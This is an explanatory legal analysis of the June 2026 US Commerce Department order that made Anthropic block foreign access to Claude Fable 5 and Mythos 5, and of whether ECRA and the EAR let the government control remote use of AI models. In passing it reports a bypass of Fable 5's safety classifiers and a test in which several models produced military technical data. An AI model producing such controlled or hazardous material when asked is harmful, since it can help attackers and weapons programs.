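# The legal powers the US government could use to cut off access to an AI model on national-security grounds

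## What did the government order in June 2026, and which legal powers are in question?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to block foreigners from using its two newest systems. Within hours the company had switched both off for every customer. Export control laws let officials restrict what leaves the country and which foreigners may receive it. Other national-security laws let the President block dealings with foreign interests during an emergency, or let the Commerce Department keep risky foreign products out of American networks. Congress didn't write any of these laws to decide who may use an AI model.

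The shutdown lasted 18 days, but the legal question remains open because Commerce withdrew the order without giving up its claim to have the power to issue it.

### The release and the shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 is meant for the general public and runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic gave only a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers access to it through Project Glasswing, a program it had started in April to help defenders find flaws in important software.

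US officials tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 2, a week before the release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes as the start of a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Trump expressly disclaimed in the order any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes.

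Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person. Lutnick's department runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In export law, a foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or an entity not organized in the United States. Anthropic announced the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing access for all users.

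Reports differ on how long the company had to comply. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* puts it at less than ninety minutes, and Spencer Fane's lawyers put it at roughly ninety. The most direct account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the order took effect immediately.

The order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could comply with a rule about foreigners only by cutting off everyone. An order can therefore affect people it does not legally cover. This matters well beyond export controls, since most of the powers in question concern dealings with foreigners and give the government little direct authority over an American using an American product.

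The government's account starts with a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found it, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

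Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers had found a bypass, but said it gave access only to routine defensive work on software flaws, which weaker public models could also do. The company argued that the finding was too narrow to justify a recall, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry.

The dispute is over how much the bypass would have helped an attacker, not whether it existed. Anthropic has published test results on this question, and Kessler referred in general terms to independent government assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

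### What Lutnick wrote on June 12

Commerce sent the letter privately. Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Reporters and lawyers have since quoted most of its operative provisions.

The central sentence appears in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts this covered:

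- sending or taking a model out of the United States (an export);
- sending it from one foreign country to another (a reexport);
- passing it on within one foreign country (an in-country transfer);
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country).

In export law, a "release" is an act that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The last item on the list covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including those in its American offices. Citizens of allied countries were treated the same as other foreigners. Gizmodo reported that Trump turned down British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

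Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS issues under ECRA. That section lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

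The stated reason was the second risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review, and Gizmodo found no mention of cybersecurity in the letter. The public argument, about a faulty safeguard on a consumer product, fits awkwardly with the legal one, about foreign spies. The two are compatible, since a spy agency could exploit a weak safeguard, but Lutnick did not connect them in the letter.

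Lutnick warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement applied "until further notice", which in practice meant until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily from that weekend on. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In the first of twelve questions, they asked Commerce to confirm that it had acted under section 744.22(b) and to identify every other authority it was relying on, including section 4817(b)(1) (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).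 On June 23, an Anthropic customer sued to have the order set aside.

The government first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter from Lutnick. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter, which was addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown; the June 12 letter had gone to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners". Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the entities named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies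 and institutions were to regain access. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of entities "at any time".

Anthropic described the approved partners as US organizations, and an American company is not a foreign person. Under the wording of the June 12 letter, Anthropic could already have served these companies' American staff in the United States if it had been able to tell them apart from their foreign colleagues. The exemption also allowed access for foreign employees and for use abroad, so no one had to check the nationality of the partners' users.

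Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as writing that, after a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risks, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's third letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement is more specific, promising designated agencies early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with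 staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". As Spencer Fane's lawyers complain, the letter sets no criteria for deciding when that has happened and includes no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Officials have treated the episode as a precedent. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next AI developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of a model whose developer stays outside the voluntary framework.

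### Statutes, regulations, orders and letters

Whether Commerce has those tools depends on a chain of legal authority. Congress passes statutes, such as ECRA, which set the outer limits of what an agency may do. Under a statute, the agency writes regulations, such as the EAR, that turn the general grant of power into detailed rules for everyone. Agencies usually publish a proposed regulation and consider the public's objections before adopting it, a process called notice and comment, but the law has exceptions that are used heavily in export control.

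An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President power to do so. Executive Order 14409 put no duty on Anthropic, but an order declaring an emergency under a sanctions statute can make it a crime for a company to go ahead with an ordinary sale.

The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for stated exports. Such a letter binds only its recipient, takes effect at once and skips notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to particular customers in China, often ahead of a public rule. The June 12 letter was new in its breadth.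 But an is-informed letter ranks below statutes and regulations and can do only what they permit. If section 744.22 does not authorize a worldwide ban, for example, Lutnick's letter cannot use it to impose one.

A license requirement works as a ban until the agency grants the company a license. An individually validated license permits a specific applicant to carry out a specific transaction. The requirement is also easier to impose than to satisfy. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. Lutnick's two later letters also bypassed the license review, because they removed the requirement instead of granting a license.

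### The five candidate powers

Lutnick relied on ECRA and one section of the EAR. Because both fit the facts imperfectly, lawyers have looked at what else the government might have used, or might use next time. There are five main candidates:

- Under ECRA, the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian and dual-use items, including emerging technologies that it identifies as essential to national security.
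- Under section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS can require a license for items that might end up with the military-intelligence services of listed countries.
- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict transactions involving foreign interests, usually through sanctions that the Treasury Department administers.
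- Under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the State Department licenses exports of military items, services and technical data through its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).
- Under the rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), Commerce can prohibit or set conditions on technology in the United States that has ties to foreign adversaries.

These five powers rest on three statutes, because section 744.22 is a rule under ECRA and the ICTS rules depend on an emergency that a President declared under IEEPA. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which dates from a separate dispute in February, is based on procurement law and limits what the government and its contractors buy.

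### Weights and remote access

How well any of these powers applies depends on what a user of the model receives. A model like Fable 5 consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

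Anthropic's customers never get the model's weights. The model runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and customers send it requests through a website or programming interface and receive only its answers. This is why the company could shut off every user within hours on June 12, and why it can watch for misuse and patch a safeguard after release.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that export controls fit the weights most clearly because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would have left the public unaffected and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguard. Rozenshtein also raised a third possibility, that the government could treat certain answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology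 themselves.

Lutnick drew none of these distinctions. The license requirement applied to "the Mythos or Fable models", and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought it was so poorly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all. Anthropic, mindful of the criminal penalties, read it as covering every conversation with a foreigner. That reading is correct only if a conversation with a model on an American server can be an export.

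## Does letting someone use a model remotely count as an export?

Letting someone use a model remotely is usually not an export under the interpretation of its own rules that BIS has published since 2009. If a conversation with a model isn't an export, the June 12 letter restricted far less than Anthropic thought, and the same limit would apply to any similar letter in the future.

Copying a model's weights to another country is an export on almost any reading of the rules, and an answer containing restricted engineering data may be one too. BIS's opinions on cloud services all predate chatbots like Claude, so lawyers have to reason from definitions that officials wrote for blueprints, machine parts and ordinary software.

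### From an item to an export

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world are subject to the EAR, apart from a list of exclusions. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on BIS's control list are labeled EAR99, and a company needs a license for them only if some other rule requires one. Anthropic's models could therefore have been within BIS's jurisdiction before June 12 without anyone needing permission to use them.

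A model isn't a physical thing, so it has to qualify as software or technology. Software is, roughly, a collection of computer programs stored in some medium. Technology is information "necessary for" purposes such as developing, producing, using, operating or repairing an item, according to the definition the Pentagon reprints in the Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions*. A note to the definition lists the forms such information can take, including blueprints, formulae, engineering designs and "models". The word "models" would help Commerce argue that an AI model counts as technology.

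The word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, as Mayer Brown points out, and next to blueprints and diagrams it most naturally means an engineer's model of a product. The note also only lists forms the information can take. To be subject to the EAR at all, the information must still be necessary for some item, and according to Mayer Brown, Lutnick didn't identify one.

Model weights could count as either technology or software under the EAR. They look like technology because they are information a computer needs to operate the model, and the Biden administration's short-lived rule classed them that way. But they are also part of a working program, which makes them look like software. The classification matters because the EAR treat software and technology differently when the recipient is a foreigner inside the United States.

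BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* contains two relevant definitions. The first is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, and applies to both software and technology. The second, a deemed export, is "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person. This counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to a Brazilian who later became a permanent resident of Canada is an export to Canada.

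The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Chicago a compiled program without exporting anything, although emailing the same program to Chile would be an export. Whether there has been an export depends on what crossed the border if the user is abroad, and on what the company released or transferred to the user if that person is a foreigner in the United States.

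Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code can be released through an inspection that "reveals" it, or through an oral or written exchange. Anyone who uses what BIS calls "access information", such as passwords or decryption keys, to cause a release needs the same authorization as for an export.

Even a clear transfer is outside the EAR if the material is already public. Under section 734.7, most unclassified technology and software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy. A developer that posts its model's weights for anyone to download and pass on can therefore remove them from EAR control.

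Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion, but that argument looks weak for the weights. Fable's subscribers got answers from the model while its weights stayed secret, and BIS says that research results a company chooses to keep proprietary are subject to the EAR. Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

But the exclusion creates a problem for Commerce. If using Fable 5 reveals its technology, then on June 9, three days before the letter, Anthropic revealed it to anyone willing to pay. Commerce would have to answer that Anthropic's terms of use restrict what subscribers may pass on, but BIS has said that copyright doesn't count as such a restriction.

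### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS first dealt with remote computing in January 2009, in a letter to a company that had asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. Sending customers controlled software, or manuals and instructions that weren't public, could still be an export.

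BIS also warned about section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programs, even through a service that is otherwise unregulated. The section now also covers some support for foreign military intelligence, the danger that Lutnick named in June. It is the closest the EAR comes to a power over services. But it applies only to particular uses and users, not to foreigners in general, and Lutnick cited a different provision, section 744.22, which covers exports and transfers of items.

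The next opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 2011, in BIS's *Advisory Opinions*), concerned a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its machines. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so made no deemed export when an administrator monitored that data. Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), objected that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the word "deemed" is there. It's a good objection. Even if BIS was right, the opinion is little help to Anthropic with its own engineers, because they handle the company's technology rather than a customer's.

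BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is much closer to the present dispute. A company asked about an online store whose customers would use all the features of software on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement. The question covered encryption programs that many foreign governments would have needed a license to download. BIS wrote that there was "no basis for a license requirement" when those governments used a program that stayed on an American server.

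*Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a post on Export Law Blog, criticized this as too literal. It argued that someone abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were on a local hard drive, apart from a slight lag. This is also the best policy argument for Commerce's position on AI. A foreign spy agency wants Mythos 5 for its ability to find flaws in software, and it can use that ability without having a copy of the model. But BIS could have applied the same argument in 2014 to software it considered sensitive enough to require a license, and it instead based its decision on where the program was located.

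BIS did write that "there may be export of technology in this context", but it didn't explain what technology it meant. The obvious candidate is whatever the server sends back to the user, which for a chatbot is the answer.

Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), stresses that these opinions depend on their facts and aren't a full set of rules for the cloud. The 2009 opinion concerned a provider that supplied raw computing power and couldn't see what its customers ran, whereas Anthropic's model generates the answers and the company screens inputs and outputs. Still, the three opinions remain on BIS's website, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry have relied on them.

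BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which created the current definitions of export and release, carries more weight because BIS adopted the rule after notice and comment. In the explanation published with the rule, BIS wrote that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal anything. Some commenters worried that the text didn't make this explicit enough, but BIS left it unchanged because it thought the meaning was already clear. BIS also wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from section 744.6 and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation.

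Commerce can argue that ECRA might allow controls on remote access that the EAR don't yet contain, because BIS states at the start of its rules that they show how far it has used its authority, not how far that authority goes. The House evidently had doubts, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to supply that power. But even if Commerce is right about the statute, section 744.22 lets BIS require a license only for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, terms that BIS has already defined.

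When BIS moved to restrict remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, it regulated what happens to the hardware and did not declare that remote access is an export. Its new rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around chip controls by renting from data centers in third countries.

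The 2009 letter describes an older version of the same technique. BIS let companies ship certain powerful computers abroad without individual licenses, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria didn't use them, even remotely. Such a condition has to be attached to an export, and a model that has never left its American server hasn't been exported.

### Treating the weights as the controlled item

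Commerce's legal case is strongest for a model's weights, because sending a copy abroad is much like sending the plans for a machine. Even Harvard Law Review, which doubts most of the legal reasoning behind the June 12 letter, accepts that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

A company could still argue that weights should be treated as object code, because humans can't read them and a computer uses them to run a program. If a court agreed, sending weights abroad would still be an export, but a foreign engineer in San Francisco could handle them without a license. Commerce has the stronger argument, because weights are values that a separate program reads and calculates with, not instructions that a computer executes. Nobody has tested this in court.

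But a control on weights would not have affected customers, and Lutnick seems to have meant something broader. His June 26 exemption, as Axios quotes it, covered exports and deemed exports of "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" to the approved partners' foreign employees. Those employees were presumably going to use the model on Anthropic's servers, not receive a copy of it. The exemption makes sense only if Commerce regarded their use as an export of the model. Lutnick's June 30 statement withdrawing the controls, quoted by Fox Business, used the same terms.

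Mayer Brown's lawyers say that treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology would be a first for Commerce. If "model" means only the file of weights, the new label changes nothing. If it means the whole running system, Commerce still has to show that a user receives that system, or learns its technology, by sending it prompts.

### Treating certain answers as controlled technology

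Rozenshtein's suggestion about outputs avoids that problem, because a provider does send the user an answer. If the answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, it fits the definition of technology, even though a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the same case at length, and compares a missile schematic in a leaked document with an identical one in a chat window.

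The article also reports a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on military export controls, questioned models from four leading American developers to see whether they would produce military technical data, which the State Department controls under separate rules. Every model did so in at least one category of weapon or equipment. The testers asked plainly and used no tricks to get past safeguards. The test shows that models can produce this kind of material, but it didn't measure how often they do. The testers also didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how useful the material is.

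Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items". A Just Security article concludes that the developer is the exporter of such an answer, at least when it runs the model itself. The article adds that civil liability is strict, so the company isn't automatically excused if a user tricks the model.

BIS's 2009 opinion supports the opposite conclusion, since it held that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data a customer produces on rented machines. But that provider was running the customer's own programs. A company whose own model generates the controlled information has a much weaker argument that it is not the exporter.

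Many of a chatbot's answers would fall outside export controls because they repeat what anyone can find in a library or online. But the exclusion for published material doesn't cover everything a public chatbot produces. A Just Security article points out that a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and that sending a reply to one customer doesn't count as publishing it.

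Commerce needs a further argument to justify a ban on all foreign access, and its best one is preventive. Anthropic cannot know in advance which conversations will produce controlled information or reliably tell which users are foreign, and someone had just shown officials a way to bypass its filter. On that view, the only sure way to prevent illegal exports was to stop serving foreigners until the flaw was fixed. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on reasoning like this, which makes the legal case depend on the disputed question of how serious the flaw was.

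Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick didn't write such an order. He required a license for the models without specifying a type of answer or a controlled item that an answer might help someone build. A user has, at most, potential access to an answer that the model hasn't written yet, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

The EAR also don't cover information that falls outside their definition of technology, which must be the great majority of what people get from a chatbot. A power to license the few restricted answers doesn't obviously include a power to stop all the others. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive capabilities and not to claim authority over AI models in general. Officials may well have intended that, but they didn't put it in writing, which makes it harder to defend.

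A narrower order would also have been hard to obey. According to Just Security, experts can take hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A company facing criminal penalties might have switched the model off anyway.

### Treating access itself as a release

Only the broadest theory would support the June 12 letter as Anthropic read it. That theory relies on distillation, in which a lab sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but picks up some of the original's abilities. Commerce could argue that if a foreign lab can extract what makes Mythos 5 valuable just by querying it, then access reveals the technology. Anthropic has helped this argument by complaining publicly that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have distilled its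 models.

Commerce hasn't publicly adopted the theory, which Harvard Law Review presents as an argument the department may make. Officials may have had the risk in mind. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

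The 2016 rule is again the main obstacle. Being able to extract something through a long series of questions looks like potential access rather than a revelation. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, or object code, as a deemed export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from one to the other. The comparison doesn't help with users abroad, because sending them object code is an export, but it suggests that the possibility of laborious extraction isn't enough to count as a release.

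Distillation also takes far more than one conversation, so the risk of it isn't a reason to treat a single question from a foreign student as an export. It might justify controls on accounts that send millions of prompts, or requiring providers to cut off customers who are plainly copying the model.

Even if distillation releases technology, the provider may not be responsible for it. BIS explained in 2016 that when a hacker steals technology from a database, the hacker, not the unwitting victim, causes the release. A company becomes liable if it knew the release would happen, and knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. By that logic, Anthropic would run a serious risk of liability if it kept serving a customer it had caught distilling its models. General awareness that some foreign labs do this is a much weaker basis for treating every foreign customer as a recipient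 of the technology.

Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Capability probably worries officials most, and Hoefer points out that no one can take it back once it has spread. But the EAR control commodities, software and technology, not capabilities. A capability comes under the rules only when it reaches someone else through one of those three.

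### Five cases

The cases below assume that BIS has validly required a license to export a model, so the only question is whether an export takes place.

If Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Toronto, that is an export because it sends them out of the United States, even if Anthropic owns the server and only Americans log in to it. According to Latham & Watkins, storing unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the company doesn't deliberately keep it in an arms-embargoed country. An encrypted backup in Toronto could therefore qualify for this exception, but a working copy almost certainly couldn't, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run them. Giving someone in Canada the key, knowing that it will unlock the weights, requires the same license as sending the weights themselves.

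If an engineer from India on a work visa handles the same weights in San Francisco, nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule can apply. Letting the engineer open or copy the file is an export to India if the weights count as technology, but not if they count as object code. A colleague who can start a training run but can't open the file has at most potential access to the weights.

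Foreign staff who only chat with an internal version of the model are in much the same position as customers. One difference, according to Just Security, is that unreleased models may lack safeguards, which would make them more likely to produce controlled information. The article recommends methods that defense contractors already use, such as logging, staff screening and limits on who can access which systems.

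When a software developer in Vancouver sends a prompt through Anthropic's API, the prompt enters the United States, and the EAR don't regulate imports. The model stays in the United States and only its answer is sent to Canada. BIS considered nearly the same situation in 2014. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, made a similar argument when it sued over the letter in June.

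If the developer asked for code, however, the program that the model sends to Vancouver is software that has left the country. Most such programs would be EAR99 items that need no license for Canada, and a license requirement for the model doesn't automatically extend to everything the model writes.

The case for an export is weaker still when the foreign user is inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston who uses the chatbot to revise for an exam. No item crosses a border, so Commerce has to show that Anthropic released or transferred technology or source code to the student, who has seen neither the weights nor the program. Harvard Law Review concludes that if this isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States. Green card holders don't count as foreign persons.

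Finally, a user in Shanghai persuades the model to explain an unpublished process for making a controlled component of a chipmaking machine. If the explanation contains information necessary to produce that component, it counts as technology, and Anthropic's server has sent it out of the country. That is an export of the answer, wherever the model is, and Anthropic is the most likely exporter. Whether the export needs a license depends on how BIS classifies the process and on the rules for China. BIS could write an order covering answers like this one without affecting the student in Boston. But Anthropic would have to recognize each such answer before sending it, and officials acted in June because they had stopped trusting its filters.

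## What does ECRA allow, and what must the government do first?

ECRA lets the Commerce Department control almost any export from the United States, usually without having to prove or publish much first. The main exception is section 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited on June 12. Under it, several agencies identify a technology together and the public can comment. Lutnick sent the letter without an interagency review or a request for comments. Whether the law allowed that depends mostly on one sentence of the statute.

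### The general power

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018. The previous export control statute had been defunct for most of two decades, and presidents had kept the EAR in force through emergency orders under IEEPA, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). ECRA has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, and Commerce doesn't need an emergency to use it.

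Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Officials don't have to find that the item is dangerous or that the buyer is hostile.

Section 4812 also covers what Americans do for certain foreign weapons programs and for "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", even if no item is transferred. Section 744.6 of the EAR is based on this power, which would let Commerce stop Anthropic from helping a Chinese spy agency without having to show that the help is an export. But like section 744.6, the power covers only activities that relate to "specific" services of this kind.

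Section 4811 sets out the purposes of export controls, and both sides of the June dispute can cite it. The threats it lists include foreign military programs and activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure, and fears of AI-assisted hacking fit that list well. But Congress also wrote that the system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and a private letter that took effect immediately was hardly predictable.

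Under paragraph (11) of section 4811, Commerce may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. Read literally, this test would be very demanding because the objectives conflict. For example, one paragraph calls for both predictability and flexibility to meet new threats. Akin Gump's lawyers read the section as a fair description of the hard choices BIS already made every day, and think it leaves the administration considerable discretion. A company would struggle to defeat an order by relying on section 4811 alone.

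Under section 4813, the Commerce Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and requires licenses for them. The Secretary also maintains, under paragraph (a)(15) in the U.S. Code, "processes to inform persons, either individually by specific notice or through amendment" to a regulation or order, that they need a license to export. That paragraph is ECRA's general basis for is-informed letters.

It's unclear how much power paragraph (a)(15) adds. A company could argue that it only lets BIS tell people about license requirements that exist for some other reason, since the neighboring paragraph on licenses is about "controlled items". Commerce could answer that Congress gave individual notice the same standing as amending a regulation, and an amendment can create a new requirement. Mayer Brown doesn't list (a)(15) among the letter's grounds, so Lutnick doesn't seem to have relied on it alone.

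IEEPA exempts "informational materials" from the President's emergency powers, and section 4813(b) of ECRA generally bars Commerce from using ECRA to restrict items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. Congress repeated this limit for emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(4). The limit applies even though Harvard Law Review describes the exemption for informational materials as one the EAR lack. If a model or its answers fall within that exemption, Commerce generally can't avoid it by using ECRA instead of IEEPA.

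### How officials identify an emerging technology

Section 4817 came out of a debate about joint ventures, in which members of Congress worried that American companies were passing valuable new technology to foreign partners, mainly in China. An early bill would have given the power to block such deals to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign investments in American companies. Congress instead told export control officials to look for important technologies that were not yet under export controls, and to control their export in any kind of transaction, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

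Under subsection (a)(1) in the U.S. Code, the President must establish and lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and other agencies where appropriate. In 2018 Akin Gump expected that BIS would mostly lead the process, because it already coordinated this kind of work. The agencies look for technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that don't already count as critical technologies under certain other controls.

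Congress didn't define "emerging" or "foundational". People cited artificial intelligence as an example during the debate, so Commerce could easily argue that a new frontier model qualifies. Akin Gump gives more weight to the word "essential", which requires more than relevance to national security and rules out controls with a purely economic purpose.

The agencies have to draw on public and classified information, on what CFIUS has learned from its reviews and on BIS's technical advisory committees. They must then take three things into account:

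- the development of the technology in foreign countries;
- the effect that export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how well export controls would limit its spread to foreign countries.

All three questions would have been contested for Fable 5. Anthropic said that weaker public models could do the same work on software flaws, and if that's right, a control on one company's product would achieve little. Rozenshtein argued that keeping foreign employees away from the weights would, over time, make it very hard for American labs to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Officials could have replied that the new models were far enough ahead of foreign ones to justify a control anyway. The statute requires the agencies to consider the questions but not to reach a particular answer.

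Subsection (a)(2)(C) requires the process for identifying technologies to "include a notice and comment period". The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether Commerce had met this requirement, but they cited subsection (b)(2)(B), which is about how strict a control should be.

Commerce has been slow to use the process. In January 2019 and August 2020, it asked the public what should count as an emerging or foundational technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticized the department for not yet carrying out the 2018 law.

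### Can a letter come before the identification?

Section 4817(b)(1) directs the Secretary to establish appropriate controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary can do this by publishing additional regulations or through "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". According to Reuters, the June letter was the first use of this power, so there is no earlier practice to show what the provision means.

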